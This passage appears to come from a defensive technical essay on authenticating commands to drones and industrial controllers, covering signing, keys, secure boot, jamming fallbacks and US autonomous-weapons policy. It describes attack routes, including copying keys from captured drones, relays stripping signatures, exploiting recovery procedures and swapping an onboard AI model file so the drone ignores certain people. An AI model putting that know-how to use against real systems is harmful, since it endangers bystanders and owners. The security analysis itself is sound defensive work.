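| Personal log-in at the console, added to any of these | No change | Somebody had logged in, if the console is sound | Block the account and also replace or cancel the console's key |
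| Encrypted radios with one common key | 1 | At most, that it came through one of the fleet's radios | Install a new key in the other 59 radios |

MAVLink's rules permit separate keys for each pair, but its standard C and Python libraries support only one key per link. PX4 has no automatic way to replace keys, so somebody has to install the new key by hand on the 9 remaining consoles and all 50 drones in the first row. Each drone's motors must be disarmed during the installation. Separate keys are also weak evidence in a dispute, because the drone holds a copy of each key and could have produced the signature itself. A private key that never leaves the console avoids this problem because the drone can't sign with it.

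*Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a certificate system built for the Portuguese Army that treats identity and permission separately. An offline authority gives every ground station and vehicle a certificate. A commander then signs a credential, a short file that names one station and one vehicle, lists what the station may do and sets an expiry time. When the station connects, each side checks the other's certificate, the vehicle checks the credential, and the two agree on fresh keys for that session. After that, each message needs only a short shared-key code to authenticate it, so the slow public-key calculations happen once per connection. The vehicle also checks each message's type against the credential, so a station with permission only to watch can't steer.

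This protection adds 25 bytes to each packet, which would bring the 45-byte command to 70, but it lets a commander move control of a vehicle from one station to another without touching either. Over Wi-Fi, cancelling one station's credential and connecting the next took about 0.3 seconds. When both stations were already connected, changing their permissions took less than 0.1 seconds. With military radios on the commander's link, either method took one to two seconds, and a first connection between commander and station took 16 seconds. These times exclude the time the commander needs to decide and press the button.

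The prototype ran on laptops, with a tablet standing in for the vehicle, so it isn't yet known whether a cheap flight computer could run it fast enough. The design also depends heavily on one commander's terminal, which issues every credential, and Rebolo and colleagues want to spread that power in later versions. A notice cancelling a stolen station's credential works only if it reaches the vehicle. If an enemy is jamming the radio, the credential remains usable until it expires. The certificate contains the station's name and network address, so even this system doesn't identify the soldier using the station.

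### Getting to the person

The cheapest way to check who is giving the commands is to require a log-in at the console. This works with drones already in service because it requires no changes to them, and it leaves a record of who was using which console. However, the drone relies entirely on the console to verify the operator. If an intruder controls the console's software, or someone else uses the console after the operator leaves without logging out, the drone will still receive commands with valid signatures.

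Alternatively, the operator could carry a card with a private key that signs each command, and the drone could check that signature itself. This costs more space. PX4 already uses a public-key method called Ed25519 to check its own software updates, and those signatures are 64 bytes long. With a link number and a timestamp, the 45-byte command would grow to 116 bytes, exactly twice its size under MAVLink signing. On the slowest radio it would take 48 milliseconds to send instead of 24, which is tolerable for an occasional order and a burden for continuous steering. (Signatures that can withstand future quantum computers are far larger, and a reply in the forum thread *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2* calls 4 kilobytes per message untenable for most uses.)

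A sensible compromise would be to require the card at the start of a session and again for a few serious orders, such as uploading a new mission, and to use the short shared-key code to authenticate the other commands. This would identify the owner of the card that opened the session, though the owner might have lent it to someone.

### Military radios and shared control

Armed forces rely on encrypted radios, and the public documents about them deal mostly with the encryption. The Department of Defense's *DoDI S-4660.04* (2011), a once-secret instruction, names the encryption device and radio waveform for video from aircraft. The department required the links that control drones to be encrypted to a Federal Information Processing Standard, a type of NIST specification. A later policy for unmanned systems that serve national security, CNSSP-28, calls for encryption on all command and control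 links, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned systems vulnerable to the enemy*. These documents don't explain how a military drone tells one authorised console from another, and the details may well be classified.

An encrypted radio keeps outsiders from reading orders and, if it also authenticates messages, from inserting their own. But Rebolo and colleagues point out that it can't stop a ground station from sending unauthorised commands if an enemy captures the station or its crew misbehaves. Cheap civilian radios have the same limitation. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* reports that the SiK radios on many small drones offer 128-bit encryption but use a single fixed key for every radio in the network.

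Allied operations make this harder because they increase the number of consoles with a legitimate reason to command a drone. NATO's standard for drone control systems, STANAG 4586, is meant to let one country's ground station work with another's aircraft. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* dates its ratification to 2002 and describes five levels of access, the lowest of which only lets a unit receive the drone's data second-hand. The upper levels extend to flying the aircraft. GlobalSpec's *STANAG 4586* explains that at levels 3 to 5, a unit other than the one responsible for the drone may operate it or its equipment.

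Rebolo and colleagues modelled their permissions on these levels, so a signed credential can let an ally use only the camera on one drone, from one console, until six o'clock. If the fleet has one shared key instead, lending the drone for an afternoon gives the ally's console control of every drone in the fleet until somebody replaces the key.

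## Why is operator authentication hard on small embedded devices?

Separate keys and signed permissions require more computing, longer messages and more keys to manage than one shared key. Recent measurements suggest that the processor is seldom the main obstacle, although developers often blame it for the lack of protection. Sending long signatures over slow radios causes more trouble, and the hardest problem is keeping keys secret on thousands of cheap machines that crash or stand unguarded.

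### Processing, memory and power

Lee, Hwang and colleagues write in *Performance Analysis of Signing Algorithms and Integrity Enhancement Techniques for MAVLink* that the computing load of MAVLink signing has led many developers to leave it out, but their own measurements make this explanation hard to believe. On a PC running a simulated drone, checking a shared-key code took 1.4 microseconds (millionths of a second). A flight controller, the small computer that flies a real drone, is slower, but even if each check took a hundred times as long, checking 50 messages a second would take only 0.7% of its time.

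The table adds measurements from microcontrollers, the cheap single-chip computers inside most small devices. Baliński, Śniatała and colleagues tested an ESP32, a chip with built-in Wi-Fi, in *Analysis of Selected Cryptographic Algorithms for Data Transmission in Airborne Networks*. The STM32 figure comes from *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026). Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam used an RP2040, which costs about a dollar, in *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (2026).

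| Task | Hardware | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Check a shared-key code (HMAC-SHA256) | PC | 0.0014 |
| Check a public-key signature (Ed25519) | PC | 0.027 |
| Encrypt and authenticate 128 bytes (ChaCha20-Poly1305) | ESP32 | 0.067 |
| Encrypt and authenticate 128 bytes (Ascon-128) | ESP32 | 0.106 |
| Encrypt 1 kilobyte (AES-128, using a dedicated circuit) | STM32 | 0.8 |
| Check a post-quantum signature (ML-DSA-87) | RP2040 | 120 |
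| Check a public-key signature (ECDSA) | RP2040 | 321 |

A large quantum computer could break ECDSA and Ed25519. ML-DSA is a post-quantum method, designed to withstand such a computer, and ML-DSA-87 is its strongest version. The RP2040 could check eight ML-DSA-87 signatures a second but only three ECDSA signatures, though this difference partly reflects which software libraries Chhetri and colleagues used. Both methods are fast enough for an order to take off but too slow for steering.

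Producing a post-quantum signature is slower and less predictable. The signer generates a candidate, tests it and starts again if it fails, which takes 3.85 attempts on average for ML-DSA-87. On the RP2040, a signature took 355 milliseconds on average and more than a second in the slowest cases. It also needed 119.6 kilobytes of working memory, 45% of the chip's total. A drone that only receives commands doesn't have to sign anything, so the console does the signing. An industrial controller that must send a signed reply within 100 milliseconds could not rely on ML-DSA with this chip. The memory problem is easier to solve than the delay. Chhetri and colleagues cite a compact version of ML-DSA's forerunner that signs using less than 7 kilobytes.

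Measurements on a real drone are rarer. In *A Novel Cipher for Enhancing MAVLink Security* (2025), Dixit, Ananthapadmanabhan and colleagues added encryption to a drone with a Cube Orange+ flight controller. Processor load rose by 2.9%, memory use by 0.024% and battery use by 5.7%. The extra battery use would shorten a 20-minute flight by about one minute. If the battery figure includes the motors, it is surprisingly high for such a small rise in processor load, and wind or differences between flights may explain part of it.

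These figures are for MAVShield, a cipher that Dixit and colleagues invented. It used fewer resources than the four established ciphers they tested. It hides a message's content but doesn't authenticate the message. They tested its security largely with statistical test suites, which can't show that a new cipher will withstand years of expert attack. An established cipher seems a better choice even if it uses slightly more battery.

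Cryptography needs very little energy. Chhetri and colleagues estimate from the data sheet that the RP2040 chip draws 79 milliwatts. At that power, checking one ML-DSA-87 signature would use about 9.5 millijoules, which is what a 100-watt drone uses in a ten-thousandth of a second. Weight matters mainly when the protection comes as separate hardware. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* describes add-on cryptographic modules for small drones and warns that encryption may require heavier or more capable hardware.

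Setting up a secure connection takes longer than protecting each message. *Atlas* (2026) found that TLS, the protocol that secures websites, added 24 milliseconds on average on an ESP32, whose built-in circuits handle much of the cryptography. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* reports that the opening exchange takes 180 to 400 milliseconds on an STM32 because the chip has to verify a chain of certificates. Resuming an earlier session or using a shared key cuts this to between 15 and 40 milliseconds. A device does this once per connection, so the delay matters little unless the link keeps dropping.

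A lightweight standard now exists for devices that have trouble running even ordinary methods. According to NIST's *Lightweight Cryptography*, the institute received 57 submissions in 2019, chose the Ascon family of algorithms in 2023 and published the standard in August 2025. One of the standard's four algorithms, Ascon-AEAD128, encrypts and authenticates data, and the others compute hashes. NIST (2025) lists medical implants and toll transponders among the devices that could benefit.

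One reason to put Ascon on a drone with a 32-bit chip is that designers can protect it more easily against side-channel attacks, in which somebody works out a secret from a device's power use or timing. This matters because an enemy may capture the drone and examine it. Ascon isn't faster on such chips, however. On the ESP32, Ascon-128 took 57% longer than ChaCha20-Poly1305. The Ascon standard has no dedicated algorithm for authentication alone, although NIST is considering one. Ascon-AEAD128 can already authenticate a message without encrypting it.

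### Long signatures on slow radios

Many small drones use a telemetry radio that sends 57,600 bits a second. MAVLink's 13-byte (104-bit) signature block takes about 2 milliseconds to send at that rate. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes (37,016 bits) and would occupy the whole link for about 0.64 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers nearly 10 metres in that time.

That delay is acceptable for commands a crew gives before take-off, such as uploading a mission, changing the boundary of the permitted area or replacing a key. It might be acceptable for sending a drone to a new waypoint far ahead. It is much too long for steering or avoiding a collision, and an emergency stop should never wait for a signature.

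The signature is also too long for one MAVLink packet. Each packet holds at most 255 bytes of content, so the signature needs 19 packets, and the drone can't check it until all 19 have arrived. If the radio loses 1% of packets at random, the chance that all 19 arrive the first time is 0.99^19, or 83%. If it loses 5%, the chance falls to 38%, and the console will usually have to resend at least one packet.

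Relays can also remove signatures from commands. In *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a developer describes attaching an ML-DSA-87 signature to the end of a command and sending it through MAVProxy, a program that forwards MAVLink traffic. MAVProxy rebuilt the command and dropped the signature without warning, cutting the message from 4,668 bytes to 41. The developer's remedy is to send the signature in pieces, as ordinary MAVLink messages that relays will forward.

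The developer would use these signatures only for serious commands, such as starting the motors or changing the flight mode, and put a short shared-key code on everything else. Another participant called this a half measure and "essentially worthless". But every command would still carry a code that an outsider can't forge, and the signatures would add evidence of who gave the serious commands. The developer also worried that the 0.5 milliseconds needed to compute a signature might be too slow for an emergency stop. Sending the signature takes much longer, more than half a second on a radio that transmits 57,600 bits per second.

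A shared key avoids much of this trouble, because the known quantum attacks on public-key methods do not give a practical way to guess a random 32-byte key. A crew can load such a key over USB, in which case the drone doesn't need a post-quantum key exchange. Some buyers will still need post-quantum signatures. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency requires ML-DSA-87 for US national security systems and expects new purchases to comply from January 2027.

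Military radios can be even slower. The tactical radios that Rebolo and colleagues tested carried 3.8 to 5.0 kilobits a second, so sending one ML-DSA-87 signature would take 7 to 10 seconds. Their system needs only short shared-key codes to authenticate ordinary messages.

Unreliable clocks complicate every scheme that rejects old messages. In the same Portuguese system, a device discards messages outside a 400-millisecond window. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 400 milliseconds in about five and a half hours, so the two sides compare clocks whenever they connect. A wider window would tolerate less accurate clocks but give an eavesdropper more time to deliver a recorded command that the drone had not yet received. A device whose clock resets when it loses power also can't check whether a certificate has expired.

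### Getting keys onto thousands of drones

Loading keys by hand is practical for a few drones but not for a large fleet. If it takes two minutes to connect a drone and install a key, a fleet of 100,000 would take one person about 3,300 hours, or 83 working weeks. Replacing the fleet's keys would take just as long each time.

If every drone held the same key, one captured drone would expose them all. The factory can instead derive a different key for each drone from a master key *K*. For the drone with serial number *i*, it computes *k_i* = *F*(*K*, *i*), where *F* is a function that nobody can run backwards, and stores only *k_i* in the drone. The owner doesn't need a list of 100,000 keys, because a guarded computer that holds *K* can calculate any of them from the serial number. Before a mission, that computer gives the console only the keys for the drones the console will fly. Anyone who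 extracts one drone's key learns nothing about the others, but a thief who steals *K* can calculate every drone's key.

With public-key methods, each drone can create its own private key when it first starts, and the factory then signs a certificate for the matching public key. The private key never leaves the drone, so a dishonest factory worker can't copy it from a file. The drone also stores the public key of the authority that approves consoles. That key isn't secret, but the drone must stop anyone from replacing it.

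Owners could also change keys by radio. *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2* suggests this for large swarms and for drones that nobody can reach before a flight, using ML-KEM, a post-quantum method by which two devices agree on a key. The strongest version of ML-KEM took 86 milliseconds on the dollar chip in Chhetri and colleagues' tests, so the chip has enough computing power. But ML-KEM doesn't verify who the other party is, so the drone still needs an older key or a certificate to confirm that it is communicating with its owner.

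Revocation means withdrawing a key. Rebolo and colleagues do it with signed lists of cancelled certificates and credentials. When a device receives a newer list, it replaces its old one, passes the new list on and closes any connection the list forbids. If each entry takes 32 bytes, a list of 100 cancelled credentials takes at least five seconds to send over their fastest tactical link.

The lists expire, and a device without a current list refuses new connections. This prevents a stolen console from connecting to a vehicle that has been out of contact for a long time. It can also prevent the rightful console from connecting, so the commander has to choose how long a list should last. A short life suits a weapon better than it suits a drone carrying medicine to a remote clinic.

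### What a captured drone gives away

More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho (2026), in *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones*, tried to copy the firmware (the built-in software) of three cheap consumer drones with inexpensive, commercially available tools. They got complete, repeatable copies from two models and inconsistent ones from the third. Their analysis found old software components with known weaknesses and none of the usual features that make such weaknesses harder to exploit. They wanted reliable copies for security research and were not looking for keys, but a key stored unprotected in the same memory would be copied too.

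More expensive drones can be just as vulnerable. PX4 stores its MAVLink signing key in a file on the drone's memory card, and according to its documentation, anyone holding the card can read, change or remove the file. Someone who briefly has the drone could copy the key and put the card back without the owner noticing. The copied key would also work on every other drone that shares it.

Suppose 1,000 drones share a key, and an enemy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of recovering any given drone each day. The chance that the key is still secret after one day is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the owner keeps replacing the lost drones, the chance after a week is less than 0.1%. The owner should therefore assume that the key will be public within days. If each drone had its own key, the same losses would compromise only the drones the enemy already has.

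A captured drone may also contain mission files, logs, credentials for other systems and the AI model. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* lists model theft among the dangers of physical access to devices in the field. The owner can cancel a stolen key by radio, but not a stolen model. The owner could train a replacement, but the thief can keep studying the stolen one for mistakes that the replacement may share.

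### When the owner loses the key

Owners probably lose keys more often than attackers steal them, so manufacturers have good reason to make recovery easy. If no console still has a drone's PX4 signing key, someone can remove the memory card and delete the key file, or reload the software through a debug port (a connector engineers use to repair and program the board). PX4 doesn't allow this through software alone, so remote attackers can't use the recovery procedure.

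An authentication key doesn't keep out someone who is holding the drone, because that person can delete the key. The drone is then as open as a new one, so a thief can become its owner the same way an owner who has lost access regains control. An exposed debug port is worse, because it lets someone replace the software and bypass every check in it.

A safer procedure would erase the old key without revealing it and require a separate recovery key that the owner keeps in a safe. A thief could then neither take over the drone nor learn a key that works on others. An owner who lost both keys would have to replace the board. That may be acceptable for a $500 drone, but at the pumping station it could mean stopping the pumps while an engineer finds and installs another controller. The station's owner might reasonably choose an easier recovery procedure and keep the controller behind a locked door.

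### Checking the software that obeys

Authentication doesn't help if someone has replaced the software that carries out the commands. Secure boot makes a device check its software each time it starts. According to Trusted Firmware, an open-source project for secure processors, the chain of checks begins with a public key and a small starting program that nobody can change. The starting program verifies the signature on the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it.

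A drone with secure boot won't run PX4 firmware that lacks the right signature, and waits for someone to load a good copy over USB. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* describes a similar setup in which owners create their own signing keys. In *Firmware code checksum, parameter checksum, and RSA firmware signing support*, a user reports that a Cube Orange set up this way rejected both unsigned and altered firmware.

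Secure boot needs no extra part if the processor supports it, but the owner must sign every update and guard the signing key for as long as the drones fly. It may also accept firmware from more people than the owner expects. The discussion *Understanding the expected behaviour after secure firmware* explains that ArduPilot's process includes three of the project's own public keys along with the owner's. Developers who hold the matching private keys can therefore sign firmware that the drone will run. The extra keys make official updates convenient, but the owner can remove them.

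Signed boot checks may not cover every chip on a device. Raspberry Pi, which makes small Linux computers, says the USB chip on one of its boards doesn't support signed firmware, although the main processor compares that firmware with a known hash. Signed boot on this board is permanent once enabled, so a thief can't disable it, but an owner who loses the signing key could be unable to update the device.

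Settings and model files need their own protection. The user with the Cube Orange asked for a separate check on critical flight settings, to satisfy Indian rules, because signed firmware alone doesn't show whether someone has changed them. An AI model in a separate file has the same weakness. If someone replaced the file that the port's drone uses to recognise people with one that ignores anyone in a yellow vest, the drone would no longer avoid the dock workers. The guard's order to fly along the quay would still be genuine, and the firmware would still be what the manufacturer signed.

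To prevent this, the drone should verify a signature on the model before loading it, and refuse older versions so that nobody can reinstall a faulty one. At the speeds Baliński and colleagues measured, an ESP32 would need 2.1 seconds to hash a 10-megabyte model with BLAKE2s, a fast ordinary hash, and 10.7 seconds with Ascon's hash. Either delay is tolerable before take-off but awkward if the drone restarts in the air. The signature shows only who approved the file, so if somebody corrupted the training data before the developer signed the model, the drone will still load it.

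Protected key storage puts a key in a chip that will use it but not release it. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* gives the ATECC608B as an example for microcontrollers. Manufacturers have to buy and mount the extra part and add a factory step to set it up. If the chip adds a dollar to each drone, a fleet of 100,000 costs $100,000 more. The chip can stop a thief from copying the key to another machine, but it can't distinguish the proper software's signing requests from those of a malicious program on the main processor, so it works best with secure boot.

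Some designs move the whole signing operation into protected hardware. *WEPWAWET-CORE* describes a circuit for small satellites that generates its own key and produces complete ML-DSA signatures, so the key stays inside the circuit. The main processor sends the circuit one job per signature, which also saves time.

Remote attestation lets a console check what software a drone is running before trusting the drone. The console sends a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old answer. A protected part of the drone hashes the software, signs the hash together with the random number, and sends the result back. The console looks for the hash on a list of approved versions. If the number and the hash take 32 bytes each and the signature takes 64, the exchange occupies a 57,600-bit-per-second radio for about 18 milliseconds.

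The greater burden is keeping the list correct for every version of the firmware, settings and model. An outdated list would cause a healthy drone to be rejected just after an update. A hash taken at start-up also does not reveal an attack that changes the software in memory an hour later. The part that computes the hash must be trustworthy too, because a separate security chip will sign a false hash if the main processor supplies one.

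Tamper protection is meant to stop someone who has the device in hand. The STM32's strongest setting permanently blocks outsiders from reading the chip's memory. It also stops the manufacturer's engineers from debugging the device, so they may never learn why a returned drone failed. Side-channel attacks are still possible when the debug port is blocked, and a determined laboratory may find a flaw in the chip. Some products could erase their keys when somebody opens the case, but the sensor needs power even after the battery is flat, and a hard landing must not trigger it.

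### Do expendable drones need any of this?

Entry-level drones commonly have limited protection, according to More and colleagues, and this is arguably reasonable for those that nobody expects to recover. A $50 security part makes little sense on a $500 drone that will fly once. If the drone's key stops working when the mission ends, an enemy who spends a month extracting it gains nothing.

But the price of a drone doesn't limit the harm it can do. A stranger who takes control of a cheap drone with a warhead can turn it on the people who launched it. Sheh and colleagues add that an attacker may want a drone only because it is the least-protected device with access to a wider network. A police force that connects a cheap drone to its dispatch system gives attackers a reason to take over the drone.

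A drone's low price is therefore a good reason to put fewer secrets on it, but it hardly justifies letting the drone obey unsigned commands, since signing adds so little overhead. An expendable drone could carry a single-mission key, no passwords for other systems, and only the part of the map it needs. It would then hold little worth protecting from a thief except its AI model, which it needs on board to work.

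## What should a device do when its operator cannot reach it?

A drone can check the signature on a message only if the message arrives. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies of the command link, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone's radio can't pick out the operator's signal. Longer keys and better signatures don't prevent this. The drone also can't distinguish jamming from a broken antenna or a console that has been switched off. It therefore needs instructions, given in advance, for what to do when it loses contact.

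### Why the link fails near the target

Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a console and a jammer transmit with equal power, and the drone is 10 kilometres from the console but 1 kilometre from the jammer, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong at the drone. Defenders tend to put jammers near what they are protecting, so the link is most likely to fail as the drone approaches its target.

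Flying low also shortens the range at which an operator can reach a drone, even without enemy interference. Over flat ground, an antenna 10 metres up can reach a drone at 50 metres' altitude from about 42 kilometres away. If the drone descends to 2 metres, the range falls to about 19 kilometres.

*Defining Autonomy*, a report by the Washington policy institute CSIS, calls this dependence on the operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, most of which crash or drift off course without a link. That description fits small piloted drones but is too broad for the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities (about 5,300 in October 2025), which can fly to coordinates loaded before launch. CSIS estimates that drones of all kinds carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war. It also estimates that three to six people work on each strike by a drone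 that a pilot flies through its camera, so jamming one such drone can waste the whole team's work.

Both armies have responded with drones that unwind a thin optical fibre as they fly. A radio jammer can't affect the fibre, and an outsider can't insert commands without access to the cable or the console. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can snag or break, leaving the drone as cut off as one with a jammed radio.

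The other response is AI guidance in the last part of the flight. The operator selects a target on the screen, and software on the drone tracks it after the link fails. If that happens 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, the software has to steer for 20 seconds. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres per hour travels about 170 metres in that time, so a drone that flew to the vehicle's last known position would miss.

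Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives two examples of drones that could keep operating after losing contact with their operators. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a US drone that dives into its target, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets, and the drones could correct their flight paths after losing radio contact.

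In both cases a person chose the target, but jamming gives armed forces a reason to hand that choice to the weapon too. Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the chief executive of Anduril, a US manufacturer, said that an operator must approve each attack by its Altius drone. If a jammer cuts the link before the operator approves, the Altius can't attack. Russia deployed its V2U drone in February 2025. The V2U can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator, so jamming its command link wouldn't stop it.

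The V2U's degree of autonomy is disputed. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded full onboard autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Differing definitions explain some of the confusion. CSIS expects a fully autonomous drone to plan its own route and choose how to strike, while the Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention.

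### Approving the mission before launch

A person can still make the decision, even if the link later fails, by authorising the mission before launch. The operator approves a target, an area, a time limit and a list of permitted actions, and the drone enforces them. A mission file containing these limits would add a target and an area to the kind of signed credential that the Portuguese Army prototype uses. The drone could follow the file without contact with any station.

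The table shows what such a file might hold for an imagined attack on a radar vehicle.

| Entry | Example | What the drone does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone and mission number | Drone 4127, mission 88 | Rejects a file for another drone, or one it has already used |
| Approving officers | Two certificates | Checks both signatures before take-off |
| Target | One radar vehicle, with images and its last known position | Attacks nothing else |
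| Area | A square with sides of 400 metres | Keeps the warhead safe outside it |
| Time limit | 40 minutes from launch | Cancels permission to attack when time runs out |
| Permitted actions | Fly, photograph, strike once | Refuses any other action |
| Fallback | Disarm, then return by the northern route | Starts this if the link fails and permission to attack has ended |
| Software and AI model | A hash of each approved version | Refuses to take off with any other version |

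The signatures cover the whole file, and the crew can load it over a cable, where even a long post-quantum signature causes no difficulty.

The time limit is the easiest entry to enforce. A drone should count the seconds since launch rather than rely on satellite time, because an enemy may be sending false satellite signals. A cheap clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million drifts by only 0.05 seconds in 40 minutes. If the drone restarts in the air, it may lose count, so it should treat a restart as the end of its permission to attack.

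Staying within the approved area is harder, because the drone must determine its own position. Suppose it has lost satellite navigation and its position estimate could be wrong by 100 metres. To be certain of staying inside the approved square, it must keep 100 metres away from every edge, which leaves a square with sides of 200 metres, a quarter of the original area. If the estimate could be wrong by more than 200 metres, the drone cannot attack anywhere in the square.

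The AI model determines whether the vehicle in front of the camera is the one the operator approved, because a signature cannot establish this. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm against a formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or how far the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if it went wrong.

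A short time limit helps here because the area a target could have reached grows with the square of the delay. A vehicle moving at speed *v* for time *t* could be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 30 kilometres per hour, that is about 3 square kilometres after two minutes and 314 square kilometres after 20. The larger area probably also contains many more vehicles that look like the target.

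Expiry is also the only way to revoke the file during jamming. The operator can't cancel it if a ceasefire begins or a school bus stops beside the radar, so a commander who allows 40 minutes accepts the risk of any change before the file expires.

The signatures also can't show how much thought went into the approval. CSIS expects that the software that assigns targets to many drones will soon begin to select and engage targets without an operator. If that software could fill in the target and sign with a stored key, the drone would accept the file as if two officers had studied it. The signing keys should therefore stay on the officers' own cards.

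### The US rule on lost communications

The United States once had an explicit rule for weapons that lose contact with their operators. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09, required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapon would not autonomously select and engage targets or target groups "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". A drone that lost its link could therefore finish an approved attack, but it could not choose and attack a new target on its own.

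The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) dropped that clause when it replaced the 2012 directive on 25 January 2023. It still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link fails would therefore have an autonomous mode, and would normally need approval from senior officials. The change is smaller than the deletion suggests, because the 2012 directive also let senior officials approve exceptions.

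The 2023 directive added a geographic limit to the existing time limit. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. If the link is dead, the operator can't provide that input, so the weapon must end the attack. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the department cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography.

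The old clause required an "authorized" operator to have selected the target. The 2023 wording omits "authorized", and the directive defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Read literally, that includes an intruder at the console. This is very unlikely to be the intention, since the directive separately requires cybersecurity and tamper protection. The omission still matters for authentication because the old wording made the operator's authority part of the targeting rule itself.

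The 2023 wording may also be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September 2026) and a review every year. Anyone designing to the 2023 text should check for a newer version.

### Return, land, hover, continue or shut down

Before a drone starts its fallback, it has to determine that the link has failed. Suppose the console sends one heartbeat message every second, and interference destroys 30% of them at random. A drone that waits five seconds without a heartbeat would start its fallback needlessly about six times an hour. Waiting ten seconds would reduce false alarms to about one every 67 hours, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 150 metres during the wait. Real interference comes in bursts, so false alarms would be more common than this.

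The heartbeats that reset this timer should be signed. Otherwise, a stranger could send them and keep a drone waiting after it has lost contact with its operator.

| Fallback | When it suits | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone knows its position and has enough battery | People under the route, and the crew if an enemy follows the drone home |
| Land | The ground below is clear | People below, and the owner, who may lose the drone and the secrets on it |
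| Hover | The break is likely to be short | Nearby aircraft, and people below if the battery runs out |
| Continue | The approval is still valid and stopping would be worse | People who have entered the area since the approval |
| Disable itself | The drone is on the ground, or only the warhead shuts down | People below if the motors stop in the air, and anyone who finds an unexploded warhead |

A sensible fallback combines several of these. The port's camera drone could hover for ten seconds, climb to regain its view of the antenna, and then return over the water, where a crash would be less likely to hit anyone. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it would have to circle instead. An armed drone could disarm its warhead before flying home.

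In war, the enemy can choose when to trigger the fallback by jamming the link. If every drone returns home when it loses its link, a jammer protects the target about as well as shooting the drones down would, and it can be used again the next day. This is a strong military argument for "continue", but continuing moves risk from the mission to people near the target, who have no say in the choice. I would accept continuing only for a fixed target or one that the operator approved a few minutes earlier.

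### Should a stop command need authentication?

A forged command to stop the motors can crash a drone, while a strict check can block a real emergency stop. Let *p* be the chance, on any flight, that somebody sends a forged stop, and *C* the harm it causes. Let *e* be the chance that the crew needs a real stop, *b* the chance that the check blocks it, and *D* the harm that follows. Authentication is worthwhile if

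*pC* > *ebD*

Suppose a drone's crew needs an emergency stop on one flight in 1,000, authentication blocks one in 100 of those stops, and a blocked stop does ten times as much harm as a forged one. Authentication is then worthwhile if forgers would succeed on more than one in 10,000 flights without it. They would surely exceed that rate against drones over a battlefield, but may not against drones in a fenced test field.

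These numbers are invented, but designers can do the most about *b*. Computing a shared-key code takes almost no time, so a genuine stop is more likely to fail because of a wrong clock, an expired certificate or a missing key. A separate stop code could avoid all three. Before each flight, the console generates a random 16-byte number, and the drone stores only its hash, so an enemy who captured the drone would not find the number. To stop the drone, someone sends the number, and the drone hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. The check needs no clock or certificate, and a safety officer could hold the number without being able to steer the drone.

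A device should also have more than one stop command. A 2-kilogram drone whose motors stop at 50 metres could hit the ground at about 110 kilometres per hour. Usually the crew will want it to hold fire or land, and each of those orders could have its own code. Cutting the motors makes sense when letting the drone fly on would be the danger, for example if it is heading for a crowd.

Factories mostly avoid the dilemma. Anyone standing beside a machine can press its emergency stop button without a password, because fences and locked doors keep strangers out and a mistaken press usually causes only some lost production. Those barriers don't prevent strangers from sending a stop command over a network, so the machine should authenticate any stop command that arrives that way.

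Industrial equipment can often reach a safe state without any command. When a fuel valve loses power or its control signal, a spring can close it. A cooling-water valve may need a spring that opens it instead. In a flood, the pumping station's pumps should keep running under the control of a local level sensor, even if a certificate has expired. Engineers can choose the safe state for each of these devices in advance, but a drone in the air has no safe state it can hold without power.

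The 2023 directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon fails. It lists jamming among the causes of failure. Read literally, the directive therefore requires that operators be able to intervene during jamming, which a radio stop command cannot guarantee.

A designer could make the weapon require a new signed permission every few seconds to continue its attack. Jamming would then stop the attack, whereas jamming a weapon that attacks until told to stop prevents the operator from stopping it. Requiring repeated permission is safer for bystanders, but an army facing jammers has more reason to reject it, because the enemy could use jamming to stop the army's attacks.

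## Can an AI system be steered by inputs that no operator sent?

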